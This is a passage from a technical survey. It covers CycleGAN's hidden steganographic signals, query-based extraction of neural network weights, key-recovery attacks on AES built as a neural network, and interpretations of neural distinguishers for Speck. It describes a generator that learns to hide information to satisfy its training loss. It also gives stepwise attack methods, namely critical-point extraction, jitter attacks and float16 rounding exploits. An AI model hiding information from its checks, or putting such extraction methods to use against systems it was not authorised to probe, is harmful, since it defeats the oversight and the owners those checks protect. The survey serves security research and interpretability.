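The effect of Δ′ depends on the map it is added to, whereas in a simple code it would mean "a tree here" on any map. When Chu and colleagues added Δ′ to the map of an entirely different photograph, it did not always produce a tree, and it sometimes produced artefacts. The same input difference can thus lead to different output differences, as in a cipher's difference distribution table. An analyst could solve for a linear rule near one map, but should not expect it to work on the next.

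The difference Δ′ also extended far beyond the tree. The distant pixels were not essential, since G still restored the tree when Chu and colleagues masked them out. The differences there may only be a side effect of instance normalisation, which CycleGAN uses to rescale values inside the network according to their average and spread over the whole image. An edit in one corner therefore slightly changes the values everywhere else.

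### Maps that decode to a chosen photograph

F produced the signals in the tree experiment, but Chu and colleagues also constructed signals without it. They picked a target photograph x\*, started from an unrelated map, and repeatedly adjusted the map's pixels to reduce ‖G(y) − x\*‖, where y is the adjusted map. This requires white-box access, because the analyst uses G's weights to calculate how to change each pixel. Almost any starting map worked, and the finished map looked the same as the original.

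The test shows that a faint signal can override the visible streets. It is weaker evidence about the code that F uses, because the search can return any signal that works, whether or not F uses it, and many ordinary networks can be fooled in a similar way. Chu and colleagues give two reasons to think this case is different. The changes needed to produce a convincing photograph became smaller during training, so G was becoming more sensitive to faint signals. Earlier studies had also found that the same attack required noticeable changes when used on variational autoencoders, another type of image-generating network. A more direct test would compare a constructed signal with the one that F produces for the same photograph.

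These all test the decoder. They establish roughly where the signal is and how strong it is, but they don't give the rule. An analyst can recover messages without the rule in this case, because training has already produced a working decoder, G. Chu and colleagues still could not write down the signal for a new photograph without running F.

The restored photographs are nearly identical to the originals, but that doesn't mean the map contains a complete copy. G has learned what aerial photographs look like, so it may need only brief hints about some regions and fill in the rest. Retellings sometimes go further, as when Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Finds A Way* that the generator learns to hide "a full-resolution blueprint of the source image".

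### Measuring how much the network relies on it

Bashkirova and colleagues consider it impossible to separate the hidden signal from the generated image, so they measured how the signal affects the reconstruction. Real street maps and label maps use a limited set of colours. The researchers erased faint variations in a generated map by replacing each pixel with the nearest of these colours, then recorded how much the reconstruction error rose. They call this measure *quantized reconstruction honesty*. They also calculated a noise sensitivity score, which adds up the change in the reconstruction over a range of noise levels.

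They tested CycleGAN and two other image translators, UNIT and MUNIT, and tried two ways of training CycleGAN to rely less on a hidden signal. One adds noise to the generated map before G receives it. The other, the guess loss, uses an extra discriminator that sees the original image and its reconstruction side by side and has to pick out the fake. Lower numbers are better in both measures:

| Network | Street maps: rise in error after rounding | Street maps: noise sensitivity | Game frames: rise in error after rounding | Game frames: noise sensitivity |
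| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CycleGAN | 21.8 | 251 | 27.4 | 447 |
| CycleGAN with noise | 12.3 | 222 | 9.2 | 94 |
| CycleGAN with guess loss | 7.5 | 235 | 11.4 | 213 |
| UNIT | 19.6 | 528 | 6.4 | 362 |
| MUNIT | 21.4 | 687 | 2.5 | 245 |

The two measures, the effect of rounding and noise sensitivity, often disagree. On street maps, the guess loss reduced the effect of rounding by about two thirds but noise sensitivity by only 6 percent. MUNIT had the best rounding score on game frames, but its label maps were much less accurate than CycleGAN's. Rounding can't make an already poor reconstruction much worse, so a low score doesn't prove there is no hidden signal.

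Bashkirova and colleagues also found signs of a hidden signal when they translated videos of one computer-generated actor into videos of another. Neither set of videos contains more detail than the other, so a mismatch in detail may not be the only cause of hidden signals.

### Suppressing the signal

Most later work tried to remove the signal rather than read it. Porav, Musat and Newman (2019), in *Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs*, placed a denoising network between the two generators. Löhdefink and Fingscheidt (2022), in *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection*, rounded the label maps of street scenes or added noise to them. Their best network scored 5.7 percentage points higher on a standard measure of labelling accuracy than the same CycleGAN without noise.

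Noise limits how much information a hidden channel can carry, but doesn't necessarily close it. By Shannon's formula for a noisy channel, a signal as strong as the noise can still carry up to half a bit per number. Bashkirova and colleagues trained a CycleGAN with noise, and it still lost accuracy when they rounded its maps.

Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Focus on Content not Noise*, filtered out the highest 50 percent of frequencies before the second translation. They wanted to generate microscope images of cell nuclei from masks, which show where each nucleus should be. In one case, an unmodified CycleGAN drew a single visible nucleus and then restored a mask containing many nuclei almost perfectly. Such pairs are bad training data, because the mask labels nuclei that the image doesn't show. With the filter, Utz and colleagues no longer saw restored nuclei that were missing from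 the image. On the more varied of their two datasets, the precision of a nucleus detector trained on the generated images rose from 74 to 94 percent. With the denoising network, precision was about as high, at 92 percent, but some hidden nuclei were still restored.

Another approach removes the reason for hiding information. Chu and colleagues suggested giving the map a fourth channel, alongside red, green and blue, to hold the extra information openly. *CycleGAN with Better Cycles* (2024) loosens the loss by also comparing general features of the images. A zebra in the restored image then needs realistic stripes, but not necessarily the original ones.

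### Looking inside the networks

*StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) moves the extra information from the image into the network's activations. The network learns a mask that picks out activations with no counterpart in the other type of image, such as those for place names when it turns a map into a photograph. It draws the photograph without these activations and passes them separately to the network that restores the map. In the standard version, the mask covered 81 percent of the place-name area, but only 26 percent of the area it marked was place names. The mask shows roughly what a CycleGAN would have to hide, but not how the original network encodes it.

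Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Secrets Are Showing*, studied 11 networks that people had deliberately trained to hide one picture inside another. They had the original cover images, so they could subtract each one from the image with the hidden picture and obtain the exact hidden signal. Most of the networks favoured middle and high frequencies. A decoder trained with only one of these networks, HiNet, could partly reveal pictures hidden by the others. When an image-recognition model used the extracted pictures to search a gallery of thousands, the correct picture came first between 0.6 and 65 percent of the time, depending on the network that had hidden it.

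Liu and colleagues then examined HiNet's decoder and found that hidden signals from different networks strongly activated many of the same internal channels. The same thing happened when they scrambled the spatial arrangement of each signal but kept its strength at every frequency, which suggests that the channels respond to frequency patterns. They say the precise mechanism is still an open question.

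Nobody appears to have published a decoding of CycleGAN's own signal from its weights or activations. An analyst could start with the tree experiment by running G on the original map and on the map with Δ′ added, then recording which activations differ. Patching those activations one group at a time could show which ones produce the tree. Repeating this on maps where Δ′ fails to produce a tree might show what else the code depends on.

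## AES built as a neural network, and weights recovered by queries

An analyst needs a network's weights to patch its activations, but many networks are available only through a service that takes inputs and returns outputs. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, showed that queries to such a service can be enough to recover the weights. They treated the weights as a secret key and chose inputs to reveal them, as in a chosen-plaintext attack. Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Neural Cryptography*, built the cipher AES as a neural network and recovered its key by submitting message "bits" that were neither 0 nor 1.

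### Finding the points where a unit switches

The weight-recovery attack applies to ReLU networks. Each unit in such a network adds its weighted inputs and a constant to get a sum z, then outputs ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). If z is positive, the unit is on and outputs z. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0.

A ReLU network resembles a block cipher, since both alternate linear layers with a simple nonlinear step. In a cipher like AES, the linear layers are public and only the key is secret, whereas in a network the linear layers are the secret. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) explain in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that the network is still easier to attack because a small enough change to its input usually switches no unit on or off, while even a one-bit change to a cipher's input disturbs its nonlinear S-boxes. Until a unit switches, the network is linear and its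 output has a constant slope.

Carlini and colleagues therefore look for *critical points*, inputs at which one unit switches on or off. The slope of the output changes there. Every other unit contributes the same amount to the slope on both sides, so subtracting one slope from the other leaves only the switching unit's contribution.

Here is the attack on a network with two inputs and one hidden unit:

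f(x, y) = 3 × ReLU(2x − 4y + 2) + 5

The analyst knows this form but none of the five numbers. They first set y to 1 and vary x. Near x = 0 the output is 5 and its slope is 0. Near x = 3 the output is 17 and its slope is 6, so the unit must have switched somewhere in between. The lines through these two points with these slopes meet at x = 1. The analyst queries (1, 1) and gets 5 as predicted, so (1, 1) is a critical point.

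Next, the analyst moves 0.1 forwards and backwards from this point in three directions:

| Direction | Output after a step forwards | Output after a step backwards | Change in slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | 5.6 | 5 | 6 |
| y | 5 | 6.2 | 12 |
| x and y together | 5 | 5.6 | 6 |

The change in slope is twice as large for y as for x, so y's weight is twice as large in size. When x and y move together, the change is 12 − 6 = 6 rather than 12 + 6 = 18, so the weights have opposite signs and are in the ratio 1 to −2. The unit's sum is zero at (1, 1), so the constant is 1.

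This leaves two candidates for the sum, x − 2y + 1 and its negative. They are zero along the same line but positive on opposite sides of it. The output rose when x went from 1 to 1.1, so the unit is on there. Only x − 2y + 1 is positive at that point, so it is the correct sum.

The analyst can now calculate the unit's output for any input and "peel off" the first layer. The remaining function is linear with two unknowns, which the existing measurements determine. After eleven queries, the analyst has recovered the full network, 6 × ReLU(x − 2y + 1) + 5.

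This matches the original network on every input, although the hidden unit's weights are half the originals. No query can reveal that factor of two, because the next layer's weight compensates for it. *Normal Alignment* (2026) points out that a negative factor, by contrast, would swap the unit's on and off sides, and nothing later in the network could undo that.

### More units and more layers

In a network with one large hidden layer, the analyst repeats these steps for every unit. Finding the sign is harder because other units also change the output on both sides of the critical point. To find it, the analyst needs an input change that alters only that unit's sum, which is normally possible if there are no more hidden units than inputs.

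With several hidden layers, the analyst doesn't know which layer a critical point belongs to. Carlini and colleagues calculate weight ratios from each point as if it belonged to the first layer. Two points from the same first-layer unit give the same ratios, while points from deeper layers give unrelated ones, so the analyst keeps the ratios that recur.

In deeper layers, the analyst can no longer change a unit's inputs one at a time, so they move the network's input in random directions, use the recovered layers to calculate what reaches the unit, and solve the resulting linear equations. About half the units in a layer are off at a typical input, and the analyst learns nothing about the weights on the outgoing connections of a unit that is off. Each critical point therefore gives only some of a unit's weights, and the analyst has to combine overlapping sets of weights from different critical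 points.

Rounding errors also build up. An error of 10⁻⁶ in the first layer grows to about 10⁻⁴ in the second, which can make the third impossible to recover. Carlini and colleagues use the rough estimates of the weights to predict new critical points, search for the true ones nearby, and solve the equations again. This reduces the relative error in a layer's weights from 2⁻¹⁵ to 2⁻³⁵ or better.

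A query-based attack recovered a handwriting-recognition network with 128 hidden units and 100,480 weights in under an hour. The attack used about 3 million queries, or 30 per weight, and the copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 4 × 10⁻⁸. An earlier attack on the same network had a worst-case error of about 34. Recovering a smaller network, with two hidden layers and 4,020 weights, took about 370,000 queries, and the worst-case error was 7 × 10⁻¹³.

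The attack's conditions favored the analyst, who knew the number and size of the layers, could submit any input, and received the raw output, calculated with 64-bit numbers. Carlini and colleagues said that adding noise or returning only a label would easily stop the attack. For many networks, they also had to try every combination of signs in a layer, which takes 2ⁿ attempts for n units.

### From signs to labels

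*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) removed the search through sign combinations. In its main method, the "neuron wiggle", the analyst starts at a critical point and moves the input slightly each way along the direction that most affects the target unit. The unit passes the change on to the output only when the input moves towards the unit's on side. Other units also respond and can make a single comparison misleading, so the analyst repeats the test at 200 critical points.

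They tested the wiggle on an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 units and 1.25 million parameters (weights and constants). It gave the wrong sign for 10 of the 2,048 units, all among the low-confidence results that the method marks for rechecking. With faster algebraic methods for the outermost hidden layers, recovering every sign would take about 30 minutes on a 256-core computer.

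In those 30 minutes, the experiment recovered only the signs. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the experiment assumed the analyst already had the rest of each layer's weights, and that the 2020 method for finding them failed in practice beyond the third layer. Liu and colleagues repaired that method and ran the whole attack on two networks with eight hidden layers of eight units. Attacking the larger one took about 930 million queries and 19.5 hours on a desktop processor. On a network with sixteen units per layer, the attack stopped at the seventh layer.

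The attack recovered 99.9 percent of the larger network's effective weights, meaning those that can influence its output. But the copy had every weight it needed for only 73 percent of inputs. About 98 percent of the weights are in the first layer, which is the easiest to recover, so missing weights in deeper layers barely lower the overall percentage. A single missing weight in the fourth layer affected 23 percent of inputs.

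When a network returns only a label, such as "dog" or "car", the analyst has no slope to measure. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, use the boundary between two labels instead. The boundary is flat except where a unit switches, so they follow it and look for bends. They report recovering 935,370 parameters this way, but they attacked each layer assuming the earlier ones were already known. They also skipped sorting critical points by unit, which would have taken weeks.

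Ito and colleagues found a further obstacle in trained networks, where some units are on for practically every input. The analyst never finds a point where these units switch, and finding one becomes exponentially harder with depth, yet their weights still affect later layers. Ito and colleagues instead use the critical points of the next layer, which gives a copy that behaves like the original as long as those units stay on.

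*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) reports a complete attack that copies a network using only the labels it outputs. The attacked networks had four or six hidden layers of sixteen units each, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98 percent of random inputs.

| Attack | Output available | Largest network | Steps left out |
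| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini and colleagues (2020) | Exact numbers | One hidden layer of 128 units | None |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues | Exact numbers | Eight hidden layers of 256 units | Finding the weights apart from their signs |
| Liu and colleagues | Exact numbers | Eight hidden layers of 8 units | None |
| Carlini and colleagues (2024) | Labels | Four hidden layers, 832 units | Recovering earlier layers, sorting critical points |
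| *End-to-End Hard-Label* (2026) | Labels | Six hidden layers of 16 units | None |

The complete attacks have therefore reached only small networks. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that they typically rely on 64-bit arithmetic, and rules them out for its own targets, larger image networks that use 16-bit arithmetic. But researchers are removing the other restrictions. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) deals with image networks whose structure the attacker doesn't know. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) defeats a defence that interferes with sorting critical points by altering how similar the units' weights are.

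### Having the weights and knowing the rule

Recovering a network's weights gives an analyst only what a white-box auditor starts with, whereas a codebreaker who recovers the key of a known cipher is finished. The copy of the handwriting network predicts the original's output to seven decimal places, but the analyst still has to work out how the network distinguishes a 3 from an 8.

Recovering an encoder's weights lets an analyst who could previously only submit messages to it probe and patch a copy. The copy's inner workings may differ slightly from the original's. Canales-Martínez and colleagues note that no query can distinguish two identical units from one merged unit, and that a unit that is always on is absorbed into the next layer. These differences don't affect the copy's predictions, but an analyst who finds a circuit in the copy can't be sure that the original has exactly the same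 one.

Conversely, an analyst who solves for the equations of a CryptoNet cipher understands the encoding without recovering any weights.

Extraction also depends on choosing the inputs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues cite a 1993 proof by Blum and Rivest that even deciding whether some three-unit network fits a fixed collection of inputs and outputs is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known for the general case.

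CycleGAN's hidden photographs would be hard to attack even with chosen inputs. Its networks aren't linear between switches because they use instance normalisation, and the rounding in an ordinary image file would hide most small changes in slope. Canales-Martínez and colleagues list language models as an open problem because text is made of separate symbols, so there are no slopes to measure.

### Writing AES as a network

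AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, encrypts 128 bits at a time. It first adds key bits to the message with exclusive-or. Each round then replaces every byte according to an S-box, mixes the bytes and adds more key bits (the last round skips part of the mixing). AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, has ten rounds.

In a talk also called *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Shamir says that researchers have repeatedly tried to train networks to compute AES from examples and always failed. The networks memorise the examples but can't encrypt anything new, because a good cipher leaves no simple patterns to learn. Gerault, Shamir and colleagues therefore set the weights by hand. Their work shows what happens to a strong cipher when a network computes it, although the encoding isn't learned. They had practical uses in mind, such as a network that decrypts its own input or checks that the input is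 authorised.

Their basic component is a *corner function*, which gives 1 for one particular combination of bits and 0 for all the others. For the combination 101, a single unit is enough:

ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1)

Half of the 256 possible input bytes make a given output bit of the AES S-box equal to 1. Adding up the 128 corresponding corner functions produces that bit, so the whole S-box takes 8 × 128 = 1,024 units. Exclusive-or takes two:

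x ⊕ k = ReLU(x − k) + ReLU(k − x)

Gerault and colleagues call this a natural implementation. It gives the correct ciphertext for every message made of zeros and ones, but it also accepts other numbers.

Shamir illustrates the danger with a guessing game. An analyst must find the special combination in an unknown corner function of n bits. With binary queries this can take about 2ⁿ attempts, because every wrong guess returns 0. If the inputs can be real numbers, the analyst needs only n queries, each of which sets every input to 0.5 and then adds n to a different one. The output is positive if that bit is 1 in the special combination, and 0 otherwise. For the combination 101, the input (3.5, 0.5, 0.5) gives 2.5 and (0.5, 3.5, 0.5) gives 0.

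### Recovering the AES key

The attack on AES uses the same freedom. The analyst doesn't know the key and can't change it, but can send a message in which one bit is slightly above or below 0. The exclusive-or with the key bit k then gives:

| Message bit | Result if k = 0 | Result if k = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| −0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

If k is 0, both messages lead to the same value, so the rest of the network produces identical ciphertexts. If k is 1, the values differ, and the ciphertexts usually do too. The analyst learns the key bit by comparing the two ciphertexts. The ten rounds of scrambling offer no protection because they cannot turn equal values into different ones.

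Shamir calls this a jitter attack and describes it as a stronger form of differential cryptanalysis, where the attacker can normally only flip bits. The sample run in the code published with *Deep Neural Cryptography* recovered all 128 key bits from 512 pairs of messages.

An obvious defence is to clip every input to the range from 0 to 1, so that the analyst can't use values below 0. Gerault and colleagues broke this version by exploiting the S-box. If the corner functions are steep enough, a small change in the S-box's input changes the output bits that are 1 but leaves those that are 0 unchanged. The input 01010010 is the only one that makes all eight output bits 0, so it is the only one for which a small change leaves the whole output unchanged.

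The analyst therefore tries different values for one byte of the message, changing the bits slightly each time, until the ciphertext stays the same. If this happens for the byte 11001010, the S-box must have received 01010010, so the key byte is 11001010 ⊕ 01010010 = 10011000. The 16 bytes have 256 possible values each, giving 4,096 pairs, the number in the sample run.

Gerault and colleagues report a 100 percent success rate against the full AES-128, and the International Association for Cryptologic Research has awarded their code a badge for reproduced results. Shamir explains that the attacks also work, with some changes, on networks with smooth units, which lack ReLU's sharp corner. These networks have no critical points, so they resist the kind of weight extraction used in 2020.

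These attacks recover the key bits that AES adds at the start, which are the whole key in AES-128 but only half of it in AES-256. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, combined the S-box's ability to absorb small changes with a test for matching results, and recovered the next 128 key bits of AES-256 in about 2³⁹ (550 billion) queries. That is far more than 512 pairs, but a tiny fraction of the 2¹²⁸ possible values for the missing half.

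*Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations* (Kwangjo Kim, 2026) had earlier reported full recovery of 1,000 random keys at each of the three AES key lengths, with a number of queries proportional to the number of rounds. This is hard to reconcile with Kim and Lee's later statement that known attacks reached only the first round key. Kwangjo Kim may have assumed that the analyst can query each round separately, which would make key recovery much easier.

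### The protected version and its rounding errors

Gerault and colleagues also designed a protected network. It first applies a step function that turns every input below about one third into 0 and every input above about two thirds into 1. Because a continuous function can't jump from 0 to 1, some inputs between those limits still produce values between 0 and 1. The network therefore calculates a mask that forces the whole output to 0 whenever any input falls in this range.

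Outside the zone, the output depends only on the ordinary ciphertext and on how far the inputs are from 0 and 1, so an analyst who knows the ciphertext of the nearest binary message could calculate it without the key. Gerault and colleagues proved for exact real numbers that fractional inputs therefore reveal nothing that binary ones don't. In their benchmark, the protection added 2.8 percent to the time to encrypt one block and 0.3 percent to the time to encrypt 10,000 blocks.

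Computers don't calculate with exact real numbers. Kim and Lee found an input value that the protected network fails to turn into a bit. They used it to recover the first round key of AES-128, which is the complete key, in 128 queries. Such a value exists in all four number formats they tested, from 16 to 64 bits, so higher precision doesn't solve the problem.

The step function itself shows how rounding can cause such a failure. One way to write it is

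3 × (ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3))

For x = 300 this should equal 1. But in the common 16-bit format float16, numbers of this size are 0.25 apart, so the two terms round to 299.75 and 299.25. Their difference is 0.5, and the step function returns 1.5. The network then adds the key to a value that isn't a bit, which the protection was meant to prevent. In a format with more digits, the same thing happens at a larger x.

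Kim and Lee blocked their attack with a clamp that limits every finite input to between 0 and 1 before it reaches the step function. The clamp doesn't change the cipher or weaken the proof for exact numbers. They leave open whether anyone can prove the whole design secure in the arithmetic that computers use, so another rounding error could still reveal the key.

### Fractional inputs to learned encoders

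A cipher that is secure when it runs on bits can thus be insecure when built as a neural network, because the analyst can submit values that ordinary users never would, such as fractions. Other functions are also at risk. Shamir notes that a network that checks digital signatures could accept a forged signature made of fractions, even if nobody can forge one made of bits.

The same trick could help with learned ciphers, most of which accept fractional inputs because they are trained by gradient descent. Abadi and Andersen didn't train their Alice network to hide messages containing fractional bits, such as 0.3. But the jitter attack compares two encryptions under the same key, and Alice received a new key for every message. An analyst would have to make Alice reuse a key or learn enough from a single ciphertext.

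In the AES attacks, the analyst can only query the network, while an attacker on an ordinary white-box software cipher can inspect the program. But the network must accept arbitrary numbers as input. A chat service accepts only text, so an analyst would need a language model's weights to give it an input halfway between two words.

Results from such inputs also need checking against ordinary messages. In the AES network, the same two units add the key to a message bit whether that bit is 0 or 0.1, so what the analyst learns from 0.1 also holds for 0. But a learned encoder may behave quite differently on inputs that were not in its training data, and a pattern that appears only on those inputs may be unrelated to the code it normally uses.

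## Networks trained to break ciphers, and what they compute

Researchers have failed to train networks to compute AES from examples, but networks can learn to find weaknesses in simpler ciphers. The people who train such a network often don't know which weakness it has found. In a few cases, cryptanalysts have worked this out using concepts from their own field.

### A network that recognises Speck ciphertexts

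The best-studied example is a network that Aron Gohr, of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, trained to attack the cipher Speck32/64. The US National Security Agency published the Speck family in 2013. This version encrypts 32 bits at a time with a 64-bit key in 22 rounds. It splits the data into two 16-bit halves, L and R, and each round combines them with a round key k:

L′ = ((L ⋙ 7) + R) ⊕ k

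R′ = (R ⋘ 2) ⊕ L′

The symbols ⋙ and ⋘ mean rotating the bits right and left. The addition is the only step that isn't linear over bits, because it produces carries.

Gohr (2019), in *Using AI for Block Cipher Cryptanalysis*, describes a network that receives two ciphertexts and must decide whether their plaintexts differ in one particular bit or are unrelated. The network is a chosen-plaintext distinguisher. The bit is a good choice because the first rotation moves it to the top of the word, where changing it can't affect any carry, so the difference after one round is certain.

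Gohr compared the network with a table that gives the probability of every ciphertext difference for this input difference. The table method classifies a ciphertext pair as "real" if its difference is more likely than it would be for random data. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Rounds | Difference table | Network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% |
| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% |
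| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% |
| 8 | 51.2% | 51.4% |

Gohr then used the network to recover keys from 11 rounds of Speck. As in ordinary differential analysis, the attacker guesses the last round key and undoes that round, but here the network scores the result. The correct key tends to give high scores. The scores for a wrong key also hint at which of its bits are wrong, so the attacker can use them to choose the next guesses and needs very few. Gohr added a classical differential path at the start to cover more rounds.

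The attack took 15 minutes on average on one thread of a desktop processor. That is equivalent to about 2³⁸ encryptions, compared with 2⁴⁶ for the best earlier attack, which needed a similar amount of data. Gohr designed the overall attack by hand but derived the rules for choosing the next guesses automatically. This selective search and the network's higher accuracy both contributed to the improvement. In a simpler attack on nine rounds with 64 message pairs, the correct key ranked first in 35.8 percent of trials with the network and 13 percent with the difference table.

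### What the network used besides differences

The network beat a table of all the ciphertext differences, so it had to be using information beyond those differences. Gohr confirmed this by adding the same random mask to both ciphertexts in a pair, which changes their values but not their difference. Without retraining, the network distinguished masked five-round pairs from unmasked ones 70.7 percent of the time.

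In 2021, Benamira, Gerault and colleagues tried to identify the extra information in *A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis*. They first trained new networks on the ciphertext differences alone. These networks did slightly worse than the difference table, with accuracies of 90.6, 75.4 and 58.3 percent for five, six and seven rounds. The original network's advantage therefore came from seeing the actual ciphertexts.

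Next, they collected real five-round pairs that the network had scored above 0.9 out of 1. For each of the most common ciphertext differences, they made 10,000 new pairs with the same difference but random values. For most of these differences, the network accepted about 75 percent of the new pairs, however common the difference was.

Benamira and colleagues had kept the keys, so they could also decrypt the high-scoring pairs by one or two rounds and look at the differences there. When they made new pairs with those earlier differences and encrypted them through the remaining rounds, the network accepted almost all of them. The differences after rounds 3 and 4 evidently predicted its decisions much better than the ciphertext differences did.

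After round 3, most of the high-scoring pairs shared a pattern in 12 of the 32 difference bits. About 88 percent of all real pairs follow this pattern, whereas a random pair has a 1 in 4,096 chance of doing so. The network accepted 99.3 percent of the real pairs that followed the pattern, which is about 87 percent of all real pairs. It accepted about 90 percent of all real pairs, so those that followed the pattern account for nearly all of its correct acceptances.

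### A substitute without a network

Benamira and colleagues then tested their explanation by building a distinguisher that contains no network. It works as follows:

1. Try all 4,096 combinations of the 12 last-round key bits that matter.
2. For each one, partly undo the last round for both ciphertexts.
3. Look up the resulting difference in a table for one round fewer. The table covers 26 of the 32 difference bits, and Benamira and colleagues built it from 10 million pairs, as many as the network had for training.
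4. Average the 4,096 probabilities and answer "real" if the result is higher than for random data.

The substitute's accuracy was 92.98 percent for five rounds, 78.79 percent for six and 60.28 percent for seven. This matched the network's accuracy for five and six rounds but was 1.3 percentage points lower for seven.

This is stronger evidence than the pattern after round 3, which could fit the network's decisions even if the network doesn't use it. Pairs that follow the pattern are almost always real, so any good distinguisher would accept most of them. The substitute has only the ingredients in the explanation, so it would do worse than the network if an important one were missing. The simpler explanation, that the network had learned the table of ciphertext differences, fails this test by 1.8 to 3 points. The substitute's shortfall for seven rounds may mean that the newer explanation is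 also incomplete, or that 10 million pairs are too few to fill a table with 67 million possible entries.

The substitute also gave the same answer as the network for 97.6 percent of individual five-round pairs and 95 percent of six-round pairs. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on only about 87 and 67 percent. But this agreement doesn't prove that the two use the same steps. Any two methods that estimate the probabilities well will misclassify the same unusual pairs, and the network is unlikely to be trying 4,096 keys one by one. The substitute shows which information is enough to reproduce the network's behaviour, but not how the network's layers process it.

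A second substitute follows the network's structure more closely. Benamira and colleagues found that the first layer mainly compares the two ciphertexts with each other and the left half of each with its right half. They replaced the middle layers with about 150 small probability tables, each covering 16 or 18 selected bits of these comparisons, and the final layers with a standard classifier based on decision trees. This version reached 92.3 percent accuracy for five rounds and 77.9 percent for six. They say this makes the distinguisher fully interpretable, but that seems too strong because they still needed the trained network to choose the bits for the tables.

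### Carries in the last addition

In *More Insight on Deep Learning-aided Cryptanalysis* (2023), Bao, Lu and colleagues identified the extra information more precisely. One clue was that Gohr's network could not detect masks that combine the same 16-bit word with both halves of each ciphertext by exclusive-or (XOR). Speck's last round key is also XORed into both halves, so such a mask has the same effect as changing that key, and it leaves the XOR of the two halves unchanged.

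Speck's second equation gives L′ ⊕ R′ = R ⋘ 2, so an attacker with a ciphertext can use that exclusive-or to calculate R, the right half before the last round, without the key. R is also one of the two numbers that the last round adds.

Suppose the last round adds x and y, where y is known, and the lowest bit of x differs between two encryptions while the lowest bit of y is the same. The lowest bits produce a carry only if both are 1, so the carry differs between the encryptions if y's bit is 1, and neither has a carry if it is 0. A difference table ignores the value of y and gives each outcome a probability of one half, but an attacker who knows y can tell which one must happen. A pair with the wrong outcome can't be real, even if its ciphertext difference is common.

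The attacker doesn't know the difference in x, but after a few rounds some bits of that difference are still predictable for real pairs. Bao and colleagues turned this into rules that raise or lower the probabilities in the difference table. The rules generally improved the table's accuracy for four to seven rounds, but adding them to the network's scores didn't help, which suggests that the network already uses them or something equivalent. A rule involving two bits would also explain the constant 75 percent that Benamira and colleagues observed, because it would reject one of the four combinations.

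Two further experiments support this account. On six-round Speck, a network given the full ciphertexts was right 79.1 percent of the time. When Bao and colleagues masked the relation between the two halves but kept the differences, accuracy fell to 75.6 percent, about the same as the difference table. They also removed Speck's last key addition, which reveals the result of the modular addition as well as y. The network then did about as well as a difference table for one round fewer, as expected if it can largely undo the last round.

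Bao and colleagues also built a slower distinguisher that calculates the probabilities systematically from the known y. It was more accurate than the network, so the network does not extract all the information available in the ciphertexts.

The newest explanation applies a form of linear analysis to the network itself. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Local Constraints Behind Fourier Analysis of Neural Distinguishers for SPECK32/64*, studied the sums of ciphertext bits that contribute most to a trained network's output. They rewrote these sums in terms of the last addition and traced their biases to specific conditions on its carries. They then trained a network for another type of attack, using real and random pairs with matching ciphertext differences so that the network could not distinguish them by differences alone. Its most important sums also came from the arithmetic, in this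 case from borrows in a subtraction.

These studies explain what the network's output depends on much better than how its layers calculate it. The calculation may be simpler than the original design suggests. *SoK*, a survey by Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, describes work that reduced the network's ten main blocks to one without a significant loss of accuracy for seven and eight rounds.

### What cryptanalysts have gained

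Explaining the networks has not yet produced much longer attacks on Speck. Bao and colleagues list classical attacks on 15 rounds of Speck32/64, while the longest attack with a neural distinguisher under the same conditions covered 14. Peyrin, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Mismatch between Neural-Discovered Differential-Linear Features and Long-Round Distinguisher Construction* that they know of no clear advantage in rounds over the best comparable classical analysis.

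Experiments by Peyrin and colleagues suggest a reason. They took a classical distinguisher for 18 rounds of Speck128/128, a larger version of the cipher, and trained a network on its middle eight rounds. The network repeatedly found sums of bits with stronger correlations over those eight rounds than the classical distinguisher's sum. But when they extended the new sums to all 18 rounds, the overall correlations were much weaker. Training rewards performance only on the middle eight rounds, so it does not favour sums that extend well to the others. After they encouraged the first layer to use few bits at a time, the classical sum appeared among the network's candidates in 9 of 30 runs, though its final decision still favoured other sums.

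Networks have been more useful for finding gaps in classical search programs. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Neural-Inspired Advances in Integral Cryptanalysis*, studied the cipher SKINNY. In integral cryptanalysis, the attacker encrypts a set of messages in which some bits take every possible value, then looks for ciphertext bits, or combinations of them, that always add up to 0 over the whole set. The networks found combinations with this property that existing programs had missed. Zhang and colleagues used these findings to improve the search method, which then found a 12-round distinguisher for the version with 64-bit blocks and keys. This distinguisher is one round longer than the previous best, but it depends on the key.

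A seven-round property that came directly from a network also extended the best integral key recovery from 14 rounds to 15. The practical gain is small, since the attack on all keys takes about 2⁶² steps and trying every key takes 2⁶⁴.

### Networks that read a chip's power use

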